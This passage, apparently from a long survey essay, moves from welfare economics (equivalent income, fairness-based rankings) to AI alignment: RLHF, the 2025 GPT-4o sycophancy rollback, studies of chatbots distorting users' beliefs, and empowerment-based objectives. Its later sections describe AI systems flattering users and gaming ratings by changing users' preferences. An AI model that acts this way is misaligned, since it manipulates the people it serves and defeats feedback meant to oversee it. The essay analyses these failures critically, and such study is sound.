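- If the Lewd cannot read it, the Prude's wish to leave it alone decides the matter, and nobody reading it ranks higher.
- If the Lewd can read it, his reading it becomes the fair outcome. Both men would rather the Prude read it, so they waive their rights, and the Prude reading it now ranks above nobody reading it.

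Kaplow and Shavell call this sort of dependence absurd. Chang sees it as the result of letting people trade their rights, since the Prude gives up his only to avoid something worse. This is a sensible account of how people bargain, but it is harder to accept as an account of which outcome is better, which is what a social ranking is for.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, a comment on the 2001 proof, also pointed out that the proof takes a society with a given set of utility functions. It shows that this society's ranking must depend on utilities alone, but not that every society must combine utilities in the same way. The proof, like Pareto indifference on its own, therefore allows a planner to count Ada's utility double because she uses a wheelchair, which welfarism as social choice theorists define it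 rules out.

In a reply under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but thought the point irrelevant to their purpose, because they were criticising principles that apply to choices within a single society, such as making the punishment fit the crime. They had already said that their framework allowed a planner to give more to Joe because he is tall. For anyone choosing a currency of advantage, this is a large concession, because the dispute is mainly about whose situation is worse and how much priority they should have.

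### Arneson's dilemma

An evaluator who accepts the Pareto principle still needs a way to compare Ivy with Jon. In 1990 Arneson argued that a Rawlsian who builds an index to do this has only two choices, both unattractive. If the index gives fish and bread the same weights for everyone, the evaluator judges some people by priorities they don't share, which Arneson saw as a kind of perfectionism. If the weights follow each person's own preferences, the index seems to measure how well people satisfy their preferences, and the theory becomes the welfarism that Rawls wanted to avoid.

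Roemer doubted that these were the only possibilities. He thought an index might agree with each person's ranking of bundles without being derived from their level of welfare, but he offered no example. Fleurbaey proved that the dilemma is real only under a further assumption, which he calls *independence of irrelevant utilities*. Under this assumption, a comparison between Ivy with one bundle and Jon with another may use only the utility each gets from their own bundle, not the utility they would get from any other.

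Suppose first that the scores measure real amounts of utility and that the index respects people's preferences.

1. Ivy with (5, 1) has a utility of 21. Imagine Kim, who values every basket at 3.5 whether it holds fish or bread. Kim with (5, 1) also has 21. The bundle and the utility are the same, and the index may use nothing else, so Ivy and Kim are equally well off.
2. Kim would get 21 from (1, 5) as well, and so would be just as well off with it.
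3. Jon with (1, 5) has 21 too. He is therefore as well off as Kim, and so as well off as Ivy with (5, 1).

For any two people with equal utility, we can invent a suitable Kim and repeat the steps. So the index must rate people with equal utility as equally well off, whatever goods they have.

Suppose instead that the scores represent only the order of each person's preferences, so we can rescale them freely. With (5, 1), Ivy scores 21 and Jon scores 9. If we multiply all of Ivy's scores by 3/7, her preferences stay the same but her score becomes 9. She and Jon now have the same bundle and the same score, so the index must rate them as equally well off, even though (5, 1) suits Ivy and not Jon. An index of this kind does not depend on preferences at all, which is the other half of the dilemma.

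Fleurbaey thinks evaluators should give up the independence assumption. Suppose Ivy has 9 baskets of fish and 3 of bread, and Jon has 7 of fish and 13 of bread. Neither has more of both. An equal division would give each of them 8 of both. Ivy would prefer this, since her score would rise from 39 to 40, but Jon would not, since his would fall from 59 to 40. That is a good reason to say that Ivy is worse off, and it depends only on how each of them ranks the bundles. But it uses their rankings of a bundle that neither of them has, so the independence assumption rules it out. Equivalent income relies on the same kind of information.

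## Equivalent income and fairness-based measures, since the 2000s

Ivy would prefer an equal share of the fish and bread to what she has, and Jon would not. So Ivy is worse off than she would be with an equal share, but this doesn't show by how much. In 1978, Pazner and Schmeidler, who had found in 1974 that efficiency can rule out an envy-free division, proposed a way to measure the difference. An evaluator picks a *reference bundle* and finds the fraction of it that each person would consider just as good as what they have.

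The reference here is an equal share of 8 baskets of each food, which Ivy and Jon both score at 40. Ivy's bundle of 9 fish and 3 bread scores 39, so she is as well off as she would be with 39/40, or 0.975, of the reference. Jon's 7 fish and 13 bread score 59, so his fraction is 1.475. A division is *egalitarian-equivalent* if this fraction is the same for everyone. If Ivy took all 16 baskets of fish and Jon took all 16 of bread, each would score 64, a fraction of 1.6. Both would be as well off as if they had 60% more of each food and split it equally.

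The scores still show only each person's order of preference, so doubling all of Ivy's would leave her fraction at 0.975.

### Equivalent income

Eden (2020), in *Aggregating Welfare Gains*, lists work of this kind going back to 1953. Since the 2000s, Fleurbaey and other economists have used the idea to compare whole lives. A person's *equivalent income* is the income that, with all other aspects of life at a reference level, they would find as good as their actual situation. If someone has income y and health h, and full health is the reference, their equivalent income is the amount y* that makes them indifferent between

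(y*, full health) and (y, h).

Suppose a nurse in poor health earns £30,000 a year and would give up at most £10,000 of it to be fully healthy. Her equivalent income is £20,000. A healthy clerk who earns £25,000 has an equivalent income of £25,000, so by this measure he is better off, even if she rates her life 8 out of 10 and he rates his 6.

Cost-benefit analysts also ask what people would pay for things, but they usually add the amounts up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this favours the rich, who will pay a lot for what they want. To calculate equivalent income, the evaluator instead subtracts the amount from the person's own income, so a millionaire who would pay £100,000 to be rid of back pain still counts as rich.

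The reference life for Ada, Ben and Cora is one in which a person can get around the city and heat their home. The sums they would give up are invented.

| | Income | Would give up to reach the reference | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | £30,000 | £8,000 | £22,000 |
| Ben | £30,000 | £0 | £30,000 |
| Cora | £12,000 | £1,500 | £10,500 |

Ben's unmet taste for wine doesn't count, because wine is one of the things he buys with his income. Cora is worst off despite her contentment.

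### How satisfaction and preference come apart

Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, explain why an evaluator who respects people's preferences should not use their satisfaction scores. They treat satisfaction as depending on the life a person has, how they rank possible lives, and a frame of reference that includes their aspirations. People's aspirations reflect their own past and the lives of those around them. If two people rank lives the same way, the one with the better life may still be no more satisfied, because she hoped for more.

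Their example compares an average Icelander, who has an income of $36,510 and a life expectancy of 81.5 years, with an average inhabitant of Sierra Leone, who has $806 and 41.8 years. If both have adapted to their circumstances, they might report the same satisfaction, yet both might strongly prefer the Icelander's life. Calling them equally well off would then contradict the judgement of both.

This is persuasive when the two people rank *all* possible lives alike. If the Icelander and the Sierra Leonean have different priorities, their agreement about this one pair of lives is not enough to settle who is better off. A general principle that whenever two people agree whose life is better, that person is better off would imply dominance, because everyone agrees that more of everything is better. It would therefore conflict with Pareto in the same way.

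A Belgian survey supports the distinction between rankings and scores. Interviewers described three situations, ranging from poverty with bad health to a high standard of living with very good health, and asked people how satisfied they would be in each. Almost everyone ranked the three in the same order, but highly educated people gave the worst situation a lower score than less educated people did.

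### Giving up independence and most of dominance

An evaluator can place the nurse at £20,000 only by knowing how she ranks a life she doesn't have, with full health and less money. Fleurbaey's condition of independence of irrelevant utilities rules out using such information. This condition and the requirement to use only the order of people's preferences together make up Arrow's independence condition.

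Fleurbaey proved that if an evaluator accepts both of these requirements, and also treats a person as equally well off in any two situations between which they are indifferent, then the evaluator must judge everybody equally well off. Avoiding that conclusion requires dropping one of the three. Equivalent income drops independence, as the comparison of Ivy and Jon with an equal share did. Dropping either of the other two leads back to one side of Arneson's dilemma.

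Equivalent income also partly preserves dominance. Of two people in full health, the one with more income counts as better off, whatever their preferences. This doesn't extend to people in poor health. Suppose a porter earns £28,000, is slightly less healthy than the nurse, and would give up £3,000 for full health. The nurse has more income and better health, but her equivalent income is £20,000 and the porter's is £25,000, because she minds her illness more.

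No other measure that respects preferences can do much better. Fleurbaey showed that anyone who accepts weak Pareto can apply dominance only along a single line of bundles, each with at least as much of everything as the ones before it. Lives in full health at rising incomes form such a line. Fleurbaey and colleagues proved that an evaluator who respects preferences and accepts dominance along a line must compare people by the point on it that each finds as good as their own life.

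This rules out satisfaction scores only for someone who accepts dominance on that line. A committed utilitarian can reply that a miserable rich person is worse off than a cheerful poor one, even if both are healthy.

### Deriving a ranking from principles of fairness

Fleurbaey and the economist François Maniquet use a similar method to rank whole outcomes. They start with principles about who should help whom, combine them with the Pareto principle, and work out which ranking follows. The principles determine both how to compare people and how much priority to give the worst-off. Fleurbaey thinks this makes concrete Rawls's remark that constructing an index is a moral and practical problem.

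Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Fair income tax*, apply the method to people who differ in skill and in how much they value leisure. They assume two principles of fairness:

- Transfers from richer to poorer people are an improvement. They use a weak version of this principle, since the general one conflicts with Pareto.
- If everyone has the same skills, the government should not redistribute at all, because any differences in income then come from people's choices about work.

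They use these to derive a simple test for tax systems. The evaluator finds the highest average tax rate that anyone with a low income pays, counting a subsidy as a negative tax. The best system is the one where this rate is lowest.

Suppose equal numbers of the lowest-paid workers work half-time for £10,000 and full-time for £20,000, and the government can spend £6,000 on each pair of one half-time and one full-time worker.

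| | Subsidy at £10,000 | Subsidy at £20,000 | Average tax rates | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | £4,000 | £2,000 | −40%, −10% | −10% |
| Plan 2 | £2,000 | £4,000 | −20%, −20% | −20% |

Plan 2 is better by this test. In general, the largest subsidies should go to people with the lowest skills who work the longest hours.

This definite result follows from assumptions that look modest, but it depends heavily on treating working hours as a free choice. A low-paid woman who works half-time to look after a sick parent does worse under Plan 2, as she would under the luck egalitarian rules that Anderson criticised. Other principles lead to different taxes. In *Help the low skilled or let the hardworking thrive?* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2007), some require progressive taxes, or no tax on incomes below the minimum wage.

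### Estimating what people would give up

Economists have estimated equivalent incomes in two main ways. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq used a survey from 2000 in which 5,340 Russians rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 5.

1. They estimated how satisfaction varied with spending, health, housing and unemployment. If a step up in health raises satisfaction as much as a certain increase in spending, that gives the rate of exchange between them.
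2. They let these rates differ by age and education. Health mattered more to older and more educated people, and unemployment mattered mainly to the highly educated.
3. They ignored anything that merely raised or lowered a person's score, treating it as a difference in aspirations.
4. They calculated how much spending each person would need to be as well off as now if they had perfect health, average housing (the median) and no unemployment.

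So satisfaction scores supply the information about preferences, even though the final measure doesn't use their level.

The second method is to ask people directly. For the MEqIn Consortium's *Measuring Equivalent Incomes*, interviewers surveyed 3,404 adults in 2,098 Belgian households in 2016. The interviewer described the respondent's own health and consumption, checked that the respondent would consider perfect health an improvement, and then asked in small steps how much consumption the respondent would give up for it. Some people misunderstood, refused or found the question too hard, but the researchers considered most answers trustworthy. On average, people would give up €85 a month for perfect health, and €102 for perfect health and a home without defects.

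The next table describes the worst-off people under each measure, meaning the bottom fifth in Russia and the bottom tenth in Belgium.

| | Worst off by spending | Worst off by equivalent income | Worst off by satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: average spending | 1,088 | 2,096 | 3,409 |
| Russia: health (1 to 5) | 2.96 | 2.26 | 2.85 |
| Russia: average age | 48 | 60 | 47 |
| Belgium: monthly personal consumption | €240 | €346 | €714 |
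| Belgium: health (0 to 100) | 68 | 64 | 52 |
| Belgium: women | 62% | 57% | 48% |

In both countries the least satisfied people spend far more than those with the lowest equivalent incomes, so a government that used satisfaction to decide whom to help would direct much of its help to people who are not poor. In Russia, the correlation between rankings by equivalent income and by satisfaction was only 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (2015) used Russian data from 1995 to 2003 and again found that the measures identify different groups as worst off.

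In Russia, the people with the lowest equivalent incomes were in much worse health than the least satisfied, while in Belgium the least satisfied were the sicker group. This is probably partly because the two methods value health very differently relative to money. The Russian estimates imply that losing one point of health is as bad as losing about 70% of spending for an older person without higher education, and about 30% for a similar young person. Belgians would give up only about a tenth of their average consumption of €800 for perfect health. Russians in 2000 may have cared more about health, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on at least one method. When spending has only a small effect on satisfaction scores, as it did in Russia, the estimated monetary value of everything else becomes very high.

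Unlike the Belgian questions, the Russian method also assigns the same priorities to everyone of the same broad age group and education. A young man who cares unusually deeply about his health can object that the evaluator is using somebody else's preferences, as he could with Rawls's representative member.

Other researchers have applied equivalent income across Europe. *Does going beyond income make a difference?* combines income with health, unemployment, housing, crime and the environment for people in the European Union from 2007 to 2011. Using survey data for 2008 and 2010, Decancq and Schokkaert found that the growth of wellbeing in Europe looks very different when the measure includes dimensions other than income and gives weight to inequality.

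### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference can reverse a comparison. The nurse has £30,000 in poor health, which she finds as good as £20,000 in full health. Suppose the clerk cares little about health and finds his £25,000 in full health as good as £28,000 in the nurse's condition. The clerk then has the higher equivalent income if the reference is full health (£25,000 to £20,000), but the nurse does if the reference is her poor health (£30,000 to £28,000).

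Fleurbaey and colleagues call the choice of reference ultimately an ethical one. They recommend full health because it seems fair to compare healthy people by income alone, whatever they think about illness. If poor health were the reference, the clerk would count as worse off than another healthy person with the same income merely because he values his good health less. They also use having a job as the reference for employment, but they see no natural reference for housing and use the median.

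Leisure also poses a problem for the envy test. In the example of Adrian and Claude, Adrian grows 100 crates of food while Claude rests. A season's rest is worth 90 crates to Adrian and 50 to Claude, so no efficient division passes the test. An evaluator can still make both men as well off as they would be if each had the same amount of food and some fixed amount of rest.

| Reference amount of rest | Adrian's crates | Claude's crates | Both are as well off as with |
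|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25 | 75 crates |
| Half a season | 85 | 15 | 40 crates and half a season's rest |
| A full season | 95 | 5 | 5 crates and a full season's rest |

All three divisions are efficient, and each treats the two men as equally well off by some reference, but Claude gets five times as much food under the first as under the last. Unlike health, leisure has no level at which comparing people by income alone seems fair, so the evaluator needs another principle for how much people owe each other because of differences in talent.

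Eden avoids choosing a reference by looking only at changes. Suppose a policy is as good for Ivy as a 50% increase in everything she consumes, and as bad for Jon as a 30% cut. If people's preferences depend only on the proportions in which they have different goods, Eden proves that just one rule satisfies Pareto and a weak form of impartiality while using only such gains and losses. It approves a policy when

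ln(1 + λ₁) + ln(1 + λ₂) + … > 0

where each λ is one person's proportional gain. Here 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05, so the sum is just above zero and the policy passes. But the rule can't identify who is worse off, and it counts a 10% gain for a rich person as much as a 10% gain for a poor one. An evaluator who wants to give the poor more priority than that has to return to comparing levels.

Another technical objection applies when an evaluator adds up equivalent incomes. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1988 that a closely related measure can rank two distributions equally but rank a mixture halfway between them lower, which can amount to a bias against equality. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that this problem cannot arise if the evaluator gives full priority to the worst-off, and matters much less if she gives them substantial priority.

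### Which preferences deserve respect

Sugden's evidence that people change their choices within minutes is a problem for surveys that ask people how much they would give up. The Belgian interviewers approached the figure in steps and asked control questions, which reduces careless answers but doesn't show that people had a settled view before the interview.

Hardship may also have changed what people want. Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that poor information or questionable social customs can distort preferences. They claim only that evaluators should respect preferences when there is no reason to think them flawed, and that satisfaction scores are not a good way to correct flawed ones. If Cora has stopped valuing a warm home, her equivalent income rises from £10,500 to £12,000, and she is still the worst off of the three. Her income counts whatever her attitude to it, so adaptation can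 hide much less of her hardship than it does in a satisfaction score. Adaptation can hide more of Ada's hardship. If she no longer wants to go anywhere, her equivalent income is £30,000, the same as Ben's, and putting ramps on the buses would not raise it.

It seems that an evaluator comparing two distributions should be able to ignore what people think about goods that are absent from both. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2007), in *Do Irrelevant Commodities Matter?*, prove that this requirement is very hard to combine with other reasonable conditions. They relate the problem to the familiar difficulty of comparing living standards in countries that consume different goods. If a reference bundle includes a fruit that grows only in Sierra Leone, what Icelanders think of that fruit will affect how well off they appear.

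An evaluator can make consistent comparisons if she restricts the preferences or distributions she considers, or applies independence less widely. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma find such limits more plausible when she compares functionings, or broad categories of goods, rather than particular products. This supports measuring health and housing, since people everywhere can be well or badly nourished even if they eat different food.

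The evaluator also decides which dimensions to include. In the Russian study, Fleurbaey and colleagues left out marriage and family life because they assumed that inequalities in the private sphere do not justify redistribution, though they admit that one could take the opposite view. With these dimensions left out, loneliness does not lower a person's equivalent income, however much she would give up to end it.

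### Is it welfarism after all?

A person's equivalent income is higher in whichever situation they prefer, so it fits one meaning of "utility". It also satisfies Pareto indifference. Blackorby and colleagues could therefore adopt it as their account of wellbeing and remain welfarists.

Equivalent income is not welfarist in Fleurbaey's sense, because two people with the same satisfaction, or the same amount of any other utility measured in advance, can have different equivalent incomes. The evaluator also needs facts about health and housing, and a moral judgement about the reference. Equivalent income therefore avoids several objections to welfarism. For example, if Ben enjoys watching the bus leave without Ada, his satisfaction rises but his equivalent income doesn't, because it counts only his own income, health, housing and mobility.

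The equal-pay case is harder. A woman who is indifferent between equal pay and lower pay with a compensating inheritance has the same equivalent income in both outcomes. If everyone else's is the same too, an evaluator who counts only equivalent income must rank the outcomes equal, even though her employer discriminates against her in one of them.

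## Satisfaction as the aim of AI systems and its critics, 2016 to 2026

In the surveys behind equivalent income, people compare whole lives step by step. Developers of AI assistants usually just ask whether a person likes an answer, which is much quicker. Such ratings have helped train chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, so it matters whether people approve of what benefits them.

### How ratings became the target

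In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a model now known as an *assistance game*. In it, a person and a robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are. The robot therefore often does better if it watches or asks before it acts.

The method that developers adopted most widely, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), is simpler.

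1. People compare pairs of answers from an AI system and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second system, the reward model, to predict these choices.
3. They then adjust the first system so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume that people make mistakes but are likelier to pick a better option. In the version that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe, the probability of choosing c is proportional to

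exp(β × E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the option with more utility. If β is 1 and Ben picks answer A over answer B nine times in ten, A's utility must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2.

Developers usually pool the choices of many raters, which changes what the same number means. Suppose 90 people out of 100 prefer directions by bus, and Ada and nine others prefer directions by taxi. The bus answer again leads by 2.2, just as it would if one slightly careless person had made all 100 choices. Bentham's sum would at least have counted how much each person gains or loses, but this lead reflects only how many people prefer the bus. An assistant that doesn't know who is asking will send Ada to a bus she cannot board.

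One response is to collect ratings more selectively. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), an AI model predicts most of the ratings, and developers use their limited human feedback for preferences that the model predicts poorly or that the developers consider more important. This could help people like Ada, but the developers still have to decide how much priority to give her, and they still count only preferences.

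### The four preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the thinking behind these methods *preferentist*. They divide it into four theses and object to each.

- *People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.* But people also make systematic mistakes, and behaviour alone doesn't show which choices are mistakes. In principle, the same choices fit someone pursuing what they want and someone perversely avoiding it. People also construct preferences from their values as they go, and may have no settled ranking of, say, career against family.
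- *Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do so too.* But an agent can leave some options unranked without being irrational. The theory also doesn't say which preferences are acceptable, so a consistent sadist satisfies it.
- *An AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.* But preferences change, conflict between contexts and depend on other people. Raters who judge how well an answer follows instructions are also not judging whether it is good for the user's life.
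- *An AI system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.* But the combined total may not track welfare or what is morally acceptable, and people can gain by misreporting what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against comfort. For general assistants, they propose that everyone affected negotiate standards suited to the system's role. The negotiators could then rule out helping the sadist. But a standard for a good assistant depends on what counts as helping someone, so the negotiators would still have to choose a currency of advantage.

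### Whether approval tracks benefit

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off before the launch, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because users in trials had rated it well.

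Users then complained about the flattery. On reflection, they disliked what they had approved of when rating answers one at a time, so the episode counts against quick ratings more than against preferences.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for less visible harm in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those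 about software.

They then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Where there were signs that harm had actually happened, users who had acted on Claude's advice against their own values gave lower ratings than average, often with expressions of regret such as "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average. Ratings seem to reflect harm only when users notice it.

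These ratings cannot show how the same person would have rated a different answer, but experiments can come closer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who got the flattering one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

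Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they later did. But if the users behave as they intended, much of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't rate the chatbot.

Training on ratings may not always make matters worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as the answers in general, so it gave little protection but did no clear damage.

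### When a system changes the preferences that judge it

A system that flatters users exploits a preference they already have. It could also earn better ratings by changing what they want. Suppose a chatbot can either help Ada arrange outings or keep her entertained at home, and two months of entertainment would lead her to prefer it. The figures show how she would rate a month of each life.

| | Outings | Entertainment at home |
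|---|---|---|
| With her original preferences | 8 | 4 |
| With her changed preferences | 3 | 9 |

The developer wants to maximize u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …, where xₜ is Ada's life in month t and uₜ is her rating of it by her preferences that month. Over six months, outings score 48 and entertainment scores 4 + 4 + (4 × 9) = 44. Over a year, outings score 96 and entertainment scores 98, so a system trained to maximize the yearly total would keep her at home.

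Measuring satisfaction over a longer period is a common remedy for flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. When a system raises satisfaction by changing people's preferences, a longer period makes the problem worse, because the changed preferences have more time to produce satisfaction.

Hardship can also change what people want, but the steps on Ada's buses aren't rewarded when she stops wanting to travel. Training rewards a chatbot for whatever raises its score, which can include changing what users want, even if no developer intended that. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a standard based on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

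Judging the chatbot by Ada's original preferences would solve the problem in this case. But it would also count against a chatbot that introduced her to music she grew to love. Requiring both sets of preferences to agree gives the developer no verdict, because they rank the two lives in opposite orders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that someone has to say which changes are legitimate, and that it isn't obvious how.

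Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (*Full-Stack Alignment*, 2025) suggest recording why people want things as well as what they choose. A system could then distinguish changes in people's wants that they would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They admit that such models are still mostly theoretical. But people's endorsement can also adapt to their situation, as it does under hardship, so after a year at home Ada might sincerely approve of what the chatbot did.

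### A capability test for AI systems

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from Sen's functionings instead of ratings. They adapt his formula for a person's functioning vector to

b = f(x; s, c)

where x is her resources, s is the society she lives in, c is her personal characteristics and f is how she uses what she has. An AI system is one of the resources, and it can also change the other terms.

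Her *value structure*, v, gives each functioning vector within her reach a score for each of her considered goals, without adding the scores up. Suppose her goals are a career and a family life, and she can choose among lives that score (8, 3), (4, 7) and (3, 3). The third is worse than the first, but neither of the first two beats the other on both goals. London and Heidari call the first two *maximal*.

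Everyone is also entitled to a minimum level of certain basic capabilities. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list of ten for these, then set two conditions that any permissible AI system must meet.

1. If a person could reach at least one life that meets every minimum, she still can.
2. For each of her maximal lives, she can still reach one that scores at least as well on every goal.

A system may therefore close off the life that scores (3, 3). If it closes off (8, 3), it must leave her something at least as good for both career and family, and (7, 9) doesn't qualify because 7 is less than 8. Many people would gladly make that exchange, but the rule stops a developer from making it for them.

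The conditions would rule out several kinds of product. One is a monitoring device that relatives install in the home of an older woman who values her privacy above her safety. London and Heidari call this unjustified paternalism. Another is a job site that uses its control over vacancies to force people to hand over private data. A third is a chatbot that encourages users to believe it has feelings so that they confide in it.

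London and Heidari allow paternalism when someone is acting in ignorance, there is no way to tell them in time, the helper knows what they would choose if informed, and the intervention burdens them less than the mistake would. Their example is pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train. They think that such cases are rare and that software will often misjudge what a person values.

On this account, a flattering chatbot offers at most a *weak* benefit, because it satisfies a passing preference without advancing the user's life plans or basic capabilities. Ada and Cora have claims if their abilities to get about and keep warm fall below the minimum, even if they are content. Ben's wine counts only if it is part of his considered idea of a good life.

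The second condition is hard to apply when people compete. A system that screens job applicants may close off the best life of everyone it rejects, even if it is accurate and fair. London and Heidari also treat a person's values as fixed, so their test cannot be used to judge a chatbot that changes what Ada wants.

### Why the same tool helps some people and not others

Separating s and c from resources helps explain why people may gain very different amounts from the same AI tool. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, argue that anyone assessing such a tool should look at personal, social and environmental conversion factors, as one would for a bicycle.

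A field experiment in Kenya illustrates a personal factor. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to business performance, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that it was harmless. But owners who had been doing well beforehand did better with the adviser, and those who had been struggling did worse. The struggling owners may have asked about harder problems, or been less able to pick out the advice that suited them.

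*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test, under which a system achieves *uplift* if every type of user does better with it than alone. Suppose an app that shortlists routes raises the utility of 90% of its users from 6 to 8 but lowers that of wheelchair users, the other 10%, from 5 to 3. Average utility rises from 5.9 to 7.5, but the app fails the test.

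Song and colleagues prove that, in their model, the system with the highest total utility never varies its shortlist at random. But in some cases only a system that does so benefits everyone, because a fixed shortlist can leave out the same people's best option every time, while a varied one sometimes includes it.

### Well-being as the target, and the case for preferences

Several recent papers argue that developers should aim at well-being directly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) recommends that they consider long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every provider offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. It cites a study by Luettgau and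 colleagues, which found that people readily took an AI system's personal advice but that their well-being did not improve.

The case for staying with preferences is partly that a company that trains a chatbot to promote well-being may be wrong about what is good for a particular user. Even if the company is right, nobody chose it to decide how hundreds of millions of people should live, whereas a government that adopts Nussbaum's list at least answers to voters. Sharma and colleagues worry about ratings, but they also think that people must discover their own values, and that a well-meaning AI system that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them. They add that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

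Developers who keep training on quick ratings still face the question of authority, because they are also deciding what to count. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that safety rules contain value judgements too, which developers often fail to acknowledge. Ratings can also differ from preferences. Someone who wants honest criticism of her business plan may still give a thumbs-up to praise.

Anderson and colleagues answer much of the objection by leaving the choice to users. A user would ask the assistant to carry out tasks, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This seems to suit people who know they are susceptible to flattery. It does less for the Claude users who came to believe conspiracy theories, because most of them expressed continued belief and no regret. They might never ask to be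 challenged, and a system trained to reduce regret would not register their cases as failures.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes to protect such users by requiring systems to be accurate, honest and lawful, while letting them adapt to people's values within those limits. A developer doesn't need a theory of the good life to stop a system from confirming an imaginary plot. But in many of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues, users asked whether to leave a partner or who was to blame for a quarrel, and checking the facts would often not settle those questions.

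## AI objectives that count people's options or shares, 2020 to 2026

An assistant trained on ratings can raise its score by changing what its users want. It has no such incentive if developers reward it for expanding what users can do, regardless of what they want. Researchers have been building simple assistants with this second kind of reward since 2020. Others have studied how AI systems divide goods and computing power among several people.

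### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. They called the measure *empowerment* and defined it as the channel capacity between actions and later states,

E = max I(a; s′)

where a is the action and s′ is the later state. I is the *mutual information* between them, which is how much knowing the action tells an observer about the state, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. If Ada has four actions that reliably take her to four different places, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the steps on the buses mean that all four leave her at home, it is zero. It is also zero if chance decides where she ends up.

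Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that the first assistants used approximations because this quantity is hard to compute. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues used how widely a person's final states would vary if they acted at random. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate empowerment. Both assistants could help someone without guessing that person's goal.

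Empowerment applies to one person at a time and counts distinguishable results, whether or not the person might aim for them. It also assumes that people use their options perfectly, so an assistant that maximises it would offer as many options as possible.

### From goals to a ranking of outcomes

To deal with these problems, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from Sen's idea of capability. Its AI system has a list of goals that each person *might* have, and doesn't try to learn which ones they actually want. It also has a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, including their mistakes. It then calculates four things.

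1. **The chance of attaining each goal.** This takes account of what other people and the AI will do, and counts for less if the goal takes longer. With a discount of 10% a step, a goal that is certain in two steps scores 0.81.
2. **Each person's power.** If C is a person's score for a goal, their power is I = log₂ ΣC^ζ, where the sum covers all the goals. The exponent ζ must be above 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which favours reliable options. Two certain goals give log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Four goals with an even chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits.
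3. **The group's power now.** This is P = −log₂ Σ2^(−ξI), where the sum covers all the people and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the weak.
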